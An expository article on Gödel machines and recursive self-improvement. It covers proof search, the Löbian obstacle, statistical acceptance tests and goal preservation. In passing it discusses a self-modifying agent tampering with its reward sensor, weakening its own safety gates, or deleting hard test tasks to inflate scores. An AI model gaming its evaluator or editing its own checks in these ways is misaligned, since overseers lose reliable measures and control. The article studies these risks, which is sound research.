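The guarantee applies to the expected total reward, though, not to each later change. A rewrite could install software that changes itself without any proofs, provided the machine had first proved that this would bring more reward on average than continuing as before. Some of the later changes might turn out badly, but the original proof would have taken that risk into account.

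### How the search divides its time

Schmidhuber's initial searcher looks for a proof by testing proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. Generating every possible proof in order of length would be the simplest method, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A short program with a loop can write a very long proof, and the searcher can find that program much sooner than it could find the proof by brute force.

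The searcher gives each technique a share of its time in proportion to the technique's prior probability, which it assigns before the search begins. If the programming language has K possible instructions, a technique w that is l(w) instructions long can have the probability

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, the searcher tries every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), running each for up to 2^i × P(w) steps and then clearing its temporary results. Each phase allows about twice as much time as the one before, so a technique that ran out of time is tried again with a higher limit. Schmidhuber calls this *bias-optimal proof search*, where the bias is the searcher's prior probabilities. The method spends little more time on any technique than its probability warrants.

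If some technique w can produce a proof of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search finds a proof in at most a constant multiple of f(k)/P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability of w. This probability does not depend on k, so the search time is O(f(k)), which means it grows no faster than f(k) apart from a constant factor, however large.

These factors can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a technique that is 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so it carries a constant factor of 10²⁰. If it needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, it won't get them until the searcher's budget reaches about 10²³ steps, in phase 77. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take more than three million years to run that many. If the technique were 10 instructions long, the budget would be 10¹³ steps, which would take the same computer less than three hours.

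The choice of language and axioms therefore matters a great deal. An instruction that replaces ten others shortens the proof technique, and adding a useful theorem as an axiom saves the searcher from proving it. Schmidhuber ended the 2006 paper by asking which theorems to add in practice.

Later searches can be faster if the searcher is still in place after the first rewrite. It can then store the technique that succeeded and spend half its time on new techniques that begin with that one. If the next successful technique has 20 instructions and the first 17 are already stored, the searcher only has to find the remaining three, and the factor falls from 10²⁰ to about 2,000. The machine still has to find the first successful technique without this shortcut.

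### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

A proof technique only has to show whether switching or continuing has the higher utility, without calculating either exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine, a self-contained piece of code, in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the gain over a long life outweighs the short time needed to make the change.

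The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the machine has 10¹² cycles left and the subroutine uses 10 percent of them. Doubling the subroutine's speed would free 5 × 10¹⁰ cycles. The rewrite takes 10⁶ cycles, and the machine can receive at most 1 unit of reward per cycle, so it loses at most 10⁶ units by switching. If the axioms imply that each freed cycle brings at least 0.01 units on average, the gain is at least 5 × 10⁸ units, or 500 times the largest possible loss. The machine can therefore accept the rewrite without knowing its total expected reward under either option.

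Near the end of the machine's life, with only 10⁹ cycles left, the rewrite would free 5 × 10⁷ cycles, and the guaranteed gain would be 5 × 10⁵ units, less than the possible loss. The rewrite might still help, but the machine could no longer prove it from these bounds.

Proving that the faster subroutine produces the same results as the old one is ordinary program verification. The hardest step is probably proving that the freed cycles bring more reward, because the proof has to account for what the machine will find with the extra time and how the environment will respond.

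Some target theorems are much easier to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

### Levin's search and Hutter's AIXI(t,l)

The proof searcher is a variant of *universal search*, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method solves problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all possible programs in parallel and checking the answers they produce. A program l bits long receives a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If such a program can find the answer, the whole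 search takes at most 2^l times as long as that program needs to run and have its answer checked. For a program of 100 bits, this factor is about 10³⁰.

Universal search cannot directly maximise reward over a lifetime, because testing how much lifetime reward a behaviour brings would take the machine's whole life. With a proof, the machine can predict the result without running the test, and checking a proof is usually quick. A Gödel machine therefore searches for proofs about behaviours instead of trying each one.

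Marcus Hutter, then a colleague of Schmidhuber's at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, had already used proofs in this way. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over a very broad class of possible environments. No computer can calculate its choices exactly, so Hutter described a computable version, AIXI(t,l), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). It considers only policies at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected reward.

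Before AIXI(t,l) acts, it generates every string of a chosen length and keeps those that prove a policy's rating of its own value is never too high. In each cycle it runs all the policies that passed and takes the action from the one with the highest rating. If the proofs are L bits long, the set-up takes time on the order of L² × 2^L, and each later cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t. With policies of up to 100 bits (l = 100), the agent may have to run about 10³⁰ policies before every action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter described AIXI(t,l)'s method of finding proofs as "blind exhaustive search" and considered it inferior to human thinking.

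Hutter's 2002 algorithm, HSEARCH, avoids the large multiplying factor for well-defined problems. It spends 10 percent of its time listing proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, 10 percent calculating those time limits, and 80 percent running the program with the shortest limit found so far. Apart from the time needed to calculate the limit, HSEARCH takes at most five times the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, plus a constant. That constant more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof, and Hutter called the bounds on it "tremendous".

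All these methods have a fixed search procedure. However long AIXI(t,l) runs, it never finds a better way to search for proofs or to choose among its policies, so its computational overhead stays the same. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher and remove this overhead, if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. It can use AIXI(t,l) as its initial problem solver and replace it later.

A Gödel machine gains this advantage only with its first successful rewrite. Until then, it relies on a variant of Levin's search and is slowed by the same kind of constant factor. Schmidhuber argued that this initial factor need not matter once the machine has found a useful rewrite early in its life. The calculation with 10²³ steps shows how important that condition is.

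A rewrite also cannot let the machine solve problems that no program can solve. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explained that any conventional computer becomes a Gödel machine with the right software. A rewrite can make the machine faster or help it use its time better.

### What a rewrite can change

The smallest rewrites might only change how the machine divides its time between solving problems and searching for proofs. Others might change the problem solver so that it experiments with its environment. Such a rewrite can have a higher expected reward even if the experiment turns out to be a waste of time, because the machine decides before it knows the result.

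Schmidhuber expected that limited rewrites would often be easier to justify than complete ones. In one of his examples, a machine has to avoid hunger, its fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. It can then change its plans for the evening and leave changes to the rest of its behaviour for later.

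The machine can also change its axioms and its utility function. According to Schmidhuber's 2009 paper, new axioms must be provably useful under the old ones. The machine judges a new utility function by its current one. It could not switch to a function just because the new one assigns huge rewards, since those rewards would have no value under the current function. This protects the original goal, including any mistakes in it. If the user has written a utility function that rewards the wrong behaviour, the machine will favour rewrites that provably produce more of that behaviour.

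A rewrite may also end self-improvement. In an environment where the best strategy is to repeat one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time. Even that rewrite would be globally optimal in the theorem's sense (Schmidhuber, 2007).

Because physical hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber considered it more realistic for a machine to prove only that statements are true with a certain probability. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement for a formal proof of each rewrite. Its framework accepts a change when statistical evidence of improvement is strong enough, and it limits the risk of error across the whole series of changes. It does not guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

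A Gödel machine cannot directly change its hardware by rewriting its software. The rule F is fixed, but the machine can act on the world through its outputs, and Schmidhuber saw no reason why it should not build itself a better computer. If its expected lifetime were 100 years, it might prove that spending the first 10 on building faster hardware would increase its total reward. Suppose its reward is proportional to the amount of computing it does on its main task. With its original hardware, it would complete 100 years' worth of work. With a computer twice as fast, it would complete 180 years' worth in the remaining 90. Building the new computer would increase its reward as long as that computer was at least 12 percent faster.

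## What must be true for a self-rewriting system to work?

The Global Optimality Theorem does not guarantee that any rewrite will occur, so several further conditions must hold before a self-rewriting system improves in practice. Most of the classic objections concern systems that require proof, but systems that rely on tests have their own difficulties.

### Useful rewrites must be provable

In 1931 Gödel proved that a consistent formal system cannot settle every question about whole numbers if it can prove basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. For any such system T, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "T does not prove this sentence". If T proved it, T could also prove that this proof exists, and would contradict itself. Since T is consistent, it does not prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

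A Gödel machine can run into the same limit. Suppose a rewrite helps only if a certain program runs forever. If the program does run forever but the machine's axioms are too weak to prove it, the machine cannot justify a rewrite that would help. Schmidhuber acknowledged in 2006 that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful, however much computing power it has.

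By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. One such property is "prints a 7 at some point". For any program X, a programmer can write a second program that runs X silently and then prints a 7. The second program prints a 7 exactly when X halts, so a general test for printing a 7 would also determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If an environment rewards a printed 7, no algorithm can sort all possible rewrites into useful and useless ones.

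Schmidhuber replied that a Gödel machine needs a proof about one particular rewrite, not a way to classify all possible rewrites, and can ignore the cases it cannot settle. Programmers regularly prove that a particular sorting program sorts correctly, although no algorithm could decide this for every program. He added that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its limited lifetime.

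This answers the objection that proof is impossible in principle, but a finite problem can still be too large to check case by case. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The machine still needs a short proof, and Schmidhuber conceded that usually nobody knows in advance whether one exists.

He also argued that people are no better off, because they cannot find a proof that does not exist either. But an engineer who cannot prove that a change is useful can try it and measure the result, as the success-story algorithm does. A Gödel machine requires proof, so it misses improvements that other learners can use.

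### The system must be able to trust its successors

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A person can assume this from outside the system, but the machine may need to prove something similar from inside it when considering a rewrite that would keep it acting on proofs.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper about agents that approve the construction of similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They called it the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed it for an agent that has a default action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. Call such an action "good", and suppose the agent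 writes its proofs in the formal system T. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will depart from its default only if T proves that the new action is good.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that the new action really is good.
3. It cannot check the successor's proofs one by one, because the successor has not written them yet.
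4. It therefore seems to need a general principle. For every statement P, T must prove "if T proves P, then P".
5. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T already proves P.
6. If T proved the principle for every P, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P. If T does not prove P, adding "not P" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

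Step 3 matters most when the successor is more capable than the agent that builds it. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as the central case in *Vingean Reflection*, where an agent has to reason reliably about later versions that may be far more intelligent than itself. The agent would have little need to build those versions if it could predict each of their proofs.

Simply giving the agent the missing principle leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. The agent can press it now or wait one step with its code unchanged. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.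 An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. But the same limitation prevents it from approving successors that are obviously safe.

### Ways around the obstacle, and what they cost

The simplest workaround uses a series of formal systems, each of which can prove that the one below it is sound. An agent that uses system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, which can approve one that uses system 5. After seven rewrites, the agent is using the lowest system and cannot approve another successor this way. Each successor also reasons with weaker axioms than its predecessor.

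Fallenstein found a series that runs upwards instead, so the rewrites can continue indefinitely. Each system trusts the next one only about statements that some computer-checkable condition holds at every step. "At no time does the system destroy the world" is such a statement if the environment is computable. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to total reward, provided the agent gives later rewards less and less weight. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

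Another approach, proposed by the mathematician Nik Weaver in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), adds a notion of "assertible" statements to the formal system, which lets an agent accept many of a successor's conclusions. To apply this to self-modification, Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. That restriction conflicts with the Gödel machine's aim of leaving no part of the software off limits. The usual logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two weaker logics that give up some of the usual assumptions.

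An agent can also stop demanding certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents approve successors like themselves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly suggests that estimators that revise their conclusions when given new arguments could plausibly trust themselves, but does not prove it. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that one early probabilistic system fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

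### How far the obstacle affects a Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle twice, once in assessing a rewrite and once in assessing what happens without it. If a machine considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that the new machine will accept only good rewrites. If it stays as it is, it will keep accepting proofs from axioms that it cannot prove consistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so the machine might by chance accept the best possible policy. They conclude that the machine can never prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

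That conclusion is too strong for a machine whose utility function takes time into account. Suppose Schmidhuber's machine is stuck in its set-up phase when it could be pressing a lever for the maximum reward. A rewrite that starts pressing immediately would earn the maximum in every cycle, while continuing would lose at least one cycle's reward, even if the machine then accepted an ideal policy. The machine can prove this without establishing that its axioms are consistent. It can also accept a rewrite that uses less energy and provably leaves every later decision and its timing unchanged, because any doubt about those decisions applies equally whether or not it makes the rewrite.

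A faster proof searcher is a harder case. The machine can verify that the new searcher finds the same proofs sooner. But to show that this is useful, it has to assume that the rewrites those proofs justify are good, and Löb's theorem makes that assumption difficult to justify. The obstacle is therefore smallest for one-off improvements and largest for changes that help the machine find further changes, which are the ones that make self-improvement recursive.

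### The world and the goal must have a formal description

A system's goal can be much easier to write down than its environment. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and searches for hidden depots. Its goal fits on one line: its reward is proportional to how long it survives, up to 100 years. For the environment, Schmidhuber assumes the Speed Prior, a probability distribution that assigns lower probability to environments that are harder to compute. Nothing in the robot's surroundings shows that this assumption is right.

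Stronger assumptions make proofs easier but apply to fewer environments. One of Schmidhuber's weaker assumptions is that the environment follows some unknown computable distribution. His strongest is that the machine can predict the environment completely. If the axioms state that the lever will always give a reward, the machine can quickly prove that it should press it. If they allow for environments where the lever stops giving rewards tomorrow, whether the machine should press it depends on how much probability the axioms assign to those environments.

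*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such probabilities are arbitrary, so a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Schmidhuber defends formal proof in an uncertain world by pointing out that machine learning researchers regularly prove results about methods for random environments. Those results hold only under stated assumptions, such as that all the data come from one fixed distribution. A proof rules out mistakes in reasoning from the assumptions but doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

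The description also has to fit inside the machine. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to be smaller than that world. For a coding agent that repairs billing software, complete axioms would have to cover the customers, the tax rules, every other program that reads its files, and the staff who can switch it off. Any workable set of axioms will leave most of this out, and a proof from them can miss whatever they omit.

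### The search must be affordable

Schmidhuber's initial searcher can need an astronomical number of steps to find even a fairly short proof technique. In 2006 he answered the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard by saying that important proofs already relied heavily on computers, such as that of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. But mathematicians had designed that proof and used the computer to check a large number of cases.

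Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber later worked on building a Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), they described a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) that could run a first implementation written in self-referential code. This work led them to refine the original design and describe several ways to organise the proof search. In a 2012 chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, they examined the technical problems of a program that inspects and changes itself while running. They had built a foundation on which a Gödel machine could run, but did not report a machine that had found, proved and carried out a useful rewrite.

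Finding proofs has since become much easier. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. An engineer could use such a model as the initial searcher of a Gödel machine, since the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any initial searcher. The model would not have to be reliable, because the machine would accept only valid proofs.

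This considerably weakens the objection about the resources needed to find proofs, at least for rewrites whose benefit follows from the code. A model might prove, for example, that a faster subroutine always returns the same results as the old one. But VP ≠ VNP is a statement about mathematical objects with exact definitions, whereas nobody has axioms from which to prove that a rewrite will help a coding agent serve its customers better next year. A prover that can derive more from its axioms still cannot supply missing facts about an open environment, and if the axioms are wrong, it may just reach a bad rewrite sooner.

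### Errors must not accumulate where tests replace proof

Most current systems avoid these problems by testing a change and keeping it if the results look better, so their success depends on the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that improvements were strongest where a formal checker could verify the results and weakest where a model assessed its own work.

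Even an honest test makes mistakes by chance, and a system that improves itself repeatedly runs many tests. Suppose it tries 100 changes, none of which makes any difference, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting an improvement. The system will accept about five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

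Now suppose 10 of the 100 changes are real improvements and the test detects 80 percent of them. On average, the system accepts 8 good changes and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. More than a third of the changes it accepts are worthless, even though the test accepts a useless change only one time in 20. If some of the 90 are slightly harmful, the system may accept a few of those too and build its next changes on them.

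A stricter threshold solves this but makes real improvements harder to detect. If each of the 100 tests has an error rate of 0.05 percent, the chance of any false acceptance stays below 5 percent. Wu and colleagues use a similar idea in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which sets a fixed limit on the sum of the error rates of all the tests it ever runs. One of their schedules gives test number k an error rate of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than 0.05, but they shrink quickly, to about 0.045 percent by the tenth test. In one of their calculations, a test with at most 512 observations had a 29 percent chance of detecting a small real improvement at the usual 5 percent error rate, and a chance of under 5 percent at the stricter one.

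Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, a way of approximating areas under curves. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. When the program kept any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of trials. With the statistical rule, it accepted no such changes in any trial. The rule raised the final success rate from 75.8 to 77.7 percent but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Much of the benefit came from better testing rather than the lifetime budget, since a plain 5 percent threshold with the same thorough tests also prevented these errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations.

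Bounding the chance of even one mistake may be stricter than necessary. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm. They tested agents that revise their own scaffolds on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. When the agents kept every change that scored higher on a validation set, an average of 45.6 percent of the accepted changes made them worse. With the new rule, the average was 2.8 percent, and the agents ended with higher scores than under the other statistical rules.

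Their guarantee allows a small loss per change, and small losses can add up. If the rule allows losses under 0.5 percentage points, 20 accepted changes that each cost 0.4 points would lower the score by 8 points without any of them counting as an error. The experiments showed no such decline. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points when the agents accepted every apparent gain.

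A lifetime budget can also end improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if no single test can provide more than a fixed amount of evidence, a system that gives each test a share of a finite budget will accept only finitely many changes. To continue, it has to gather more evidence per test or accept more risk. Their method also prevents the system from editing the evaluator, the test data and the error accounts. A Gödel machine can replace its proof checker if it proves that doing so is useful, but a Statistical Gödel Machine cannot use its ordinary tests to approve a change to the tests.

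### When self-modification destroys the ability to learn

A system can also damage its ability to learn later through changes that each look like an improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this conflict the *utility-learning tension*. The paper measures the flexibility of a family of predictors by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

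One of their examples is a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points. With ten examples and degree nine, the learner can therefore score perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, so the score is no evidence of how well it will classify new points. Suppose the learner may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility. A higher degree never worsens the fit to the existing data, so if the utility function rewards flexibility as well as fit, the learner will keep raising the degree.

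Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, of everything it can turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on separate validation data and stays within a family whose flexibility is capped. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the initial error is 30 percent, the best possible error within the cap is 10 percent, and each change must reduce the error by at least one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

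The result concerns a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of data, and a system that loses this guarantee may still learn some tasks. Large neural networks often generalise well even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions can change what it observes later. The theorem does not refute the Gödel machine, because the learner it describes accepts a change if it can prove an immediate gain in utility, while a Gödel machine has to consider the rest of its life, including any damage to its later learning.

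Wang and colleagues note that if the learner can edit the gates, it may gain utility by weakening the cap. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the limit, but they do not claim to have solved the resulting regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. If an agent's flexibility grows without limit, a finite number of human corrections may no longer determine how it behaves in new situations.

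### The goal must survive rewriting

A Gödel machine changes its utility function only if the change is better according to the current one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that calculate expected utility instead of searching for proofs. If such an agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases expected utility under its current utility function, it will not replace that function.

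Tom Everitt and colleagues examined when this argument fails in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of programs it repairs, and it expects to repair six over the next ten days. It could switch to a new utility function that gives it one point a day for doing nothing. Three agents would evaluate this option differently:

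| How the agent evaluates the switch | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses whichever utility function it will have later | 6 | 10 | It switches and stops working |
| Uses its current function, but assumes its later behaviour will not change | 6 | 6 | It is indifferent and may switch by accident |
| Uses its current function and foresees that it will stop working | 6 | 0 | It keeps its goal |

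The Gödel machine belongs in the last row because its target theorem applies the current utility function to everything that follows from the rewrite. This protects only the function's formula. Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function adds up reward signals that arrive as inputs, so a machine that tampers with the sensor and sends itself the maximum signal scores very well without changing the function. A model-based utility function is meant to avoid this by valuing the state of the world that the agent infers from its inputs, which makes the agent depend on the accuracy of its model.

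Statistical acceptance rules offer similar protection with a similar limit. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to a fixed score and a fixed distribution of test tasks. If the score is a poor measure of what the designers want, the rule will reliably select changes that raise the score, whether or not they help the designers.

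## What separates a system that rewrites itself from one improved by an outside loop?

A system that rewrites its own learning algorithm and an agent in an external learning loop can look alike from the outside, since both get better with experience. Four questions separate them:

1. What can change? It may be the agent's notes, its code, its weights or the procedure that makes the changes.
2. Who or what proposes a change?
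3. Who or what judges it?
4. Does a change that stays in place alter how the system makes the next one?

The first three questions apply to any improvement loop. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides each round into generating a candidate, getting feedback on it and deciding what to keep. It calls an agent's improvement recursive if the agent modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system for later tasks and further modifications. An agent that adds notes to its own memory meets that definition even if the way it writes them never changes. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) uses four criteria close to the questions above: a target system open to inspection, a component that modifies it, selection guided by feedback, and "recursive continuation".

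The fourth question is decisive because an agent can do well on the others and still never get better at improving. It might access all its own files, propose every change itself and need no human judge, yet respond to each failure with the same routine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the same idea to Yudkowsky, who held that recursive self-improvement had to increase a system's ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

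Any lasting change to an agent affects the next round of improvement in a trivial way. The agent starts that round with different notes, code or weights, so it fails differently and gives the improvement procedure different evidence. The procedure itself may still be the same. To check, an experimenter can take the procedure from before the change and from after it, and give both the same agent to improve and the same failure to work from. If they make the same kinds of edits, only the agent has changed.

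### Why the weights don't settle it

Ordinary training changes a network's weights millions of times, but the algorithm that changes them stays the same, so changing weights is not enough to make a system self-rewriting. This is true even when a model learns from its own output. In STaR, a 2022 method, a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from experience, classes STaR as a fixed loop because the recipe for producing, filtering and training on the data never changes.

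An agent can rewrite its improvement procedure without changing its model's weights, because the procedure may be in a text file, a program or a memory store. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore ranks claims by what an experiment establishes, whether the change is in weights, memory or code. The lowest level is adapting within one task, followed by lasting gains in ability, then an inherited change to the learning process, and finally a verified gain in the improver.

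### One agent, two rounds

Suppose the coding agent that failed on 29 February later fails again, for an unrelated reason. Its repair to the billing program splits a $100 charge among three customers and bills each $33.33, which leaves a cent unpaid. Four versions of the agent have learned from the first failure in different ways.

One version stores notes, which its frozen model writes by following a fixed instruction. Its note about leap years doesn't help when a split charge comes out a cent short, so the model follows the same instruction to write another note, "check that split charges add up to the total".

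Another version is improved by training its weights. After the first failure, a training program generated a thousand practice tasks about dates, rewarded the repairs that passed, and adjusted the weights by a fixed formula. It now does the same with a thousand tasks about split charges. The model may learn faster this time because the first round made it a better programmer, but the training program still uses the same formula to turn rewards into new weights.

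In the next version, a separate editor, which is a frozen model with its own instructions, revises the agent's code. In round one, it reads the record of the failure and adds a tool that tests each repair with the dates 28 February, 29 February and 1 March. In round two, it follows the same instructions and adds a tool that checks totals. The agent now has two new tools, but the editor has not changed.

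The last version has an editor that can also revise itself. In round one it added the same date tool, then reviewed its own work and replaced the instruction "add a check for the input that failed" with "find out which kinds of input the tests never covered, and add a check for each kind". When the cent goes missing, it writes a tool that tries zero, negative and indivisible amounts on every repair, instead of checking only split charges. It will also follow its new instructions the next time it revises them.

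| How the agent improves | What can change | What proposes changes | What judges them | Does round one alter how round two's change is made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Memory | Frozen model with a fixed instruction | Fifty fixed tasks | No |
| Weight training | Weights | Fixed training program | Fifty fixed tasks | No |
| Fixed editor | The agent's code | The editor | Fifty fixed tasks | No |
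| Revisable editor | The agent's code and the editor | The editor | Fifty fixed tasks | Yes |

Scores alone would not show this difference. The agent with the fixed editor might pass 20 of the fifty tasks at first, then 26, then 31, while the agent with the revisable editor passes 20, 25 and 30. The editor's new instructions could even be worse than the old ones. As Luo and colleagues note, a fixed improver can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion.

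The note-taking agent can also start to rewrite itself without new machinery. Suppose its model reads the old notes whenever it writes a new one, and one of them is "state the general rule, not the single case". That note changes how the agent writes all its later notes. The weights are still frozen and the engineers' instruction is the same, but the answer to the fourth question is now a weak yes.

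### Other ways to draw the line

Ren and colleagues, whose formal definition also covers agents in an external learning loop, link recursion to *meta-level skills*. A skill is an update that the agent stores and can reuse. An object-level skill acts on the task, like the tool that tries out dates, while a meta-level skill acts on the agent itself, like a stored routine for rewriting its prompts. Once the agent improves that routine, the update operator has become part of what it updates. This is consistent with the fourth question, and their survey traces the idea to Schmidhuber's work of 1987, 1993 and 2003.

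Chen and colleagues draw the line mainly at the evaluator. In *bounded self-refinement*, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. They place nearly all the papers they surveyed on the bounded side. The agent with the revisable editor would also be bounded as long as its fifty tasks stay fixed, and so would Schmidhuber's 1994 learner, whose reward comes from its environment. Both are recursive in the strict sense, which allows an outside evaluator. Chen and colleagues' division is more useful for checking whether a system must still meet an outside standard.

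Their survey sorts methods by what improves and by who validates the improvement. They point out that a system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its way of doing research would appear in three separate categories, and the sorting wouldn't show that each step grew out of the one before. They also describe a failure called "scientific amnesia", in which behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but no knowledge of method accumulates. The fourth question is whether that knowledge accumulates.

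A fixed evaluator also makes results comparable. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the meaning of a measured gain depends on what the system cannot rewrite, and rewriting the verifier invalidates all earlier results. If the revisable editor could delete ten hard tasks from a set of 50, going from 25 out of 50 to 30 out of 40 would not show progress. However, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) lists the verifier among the things a robot's improvement procedure may change.

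*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan et al., 2026) ranks systems on five levels by how much of their own improvement process they control. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported that people do most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it also improves its method of improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its own loop at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

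Autonomy and recursion are separate properties, though. A fixed editor could run unsupervised for months, while engineers might have to approve every change that a self-revising editor makes to itself. The fixed editor would be more autonomous, but only the self-revising one would change how it makes edits.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Duan et al., 2026) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing two kinds of recursion at the top level. Recursion is *structural* when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and *effective* when an independent assessment finds that the revision produces better successors on a comparable budget. The revisable editor is structurally recursive as soon as it follows its new instructions, but determining whether it is effectively recursive requires comparing it with the old editor.

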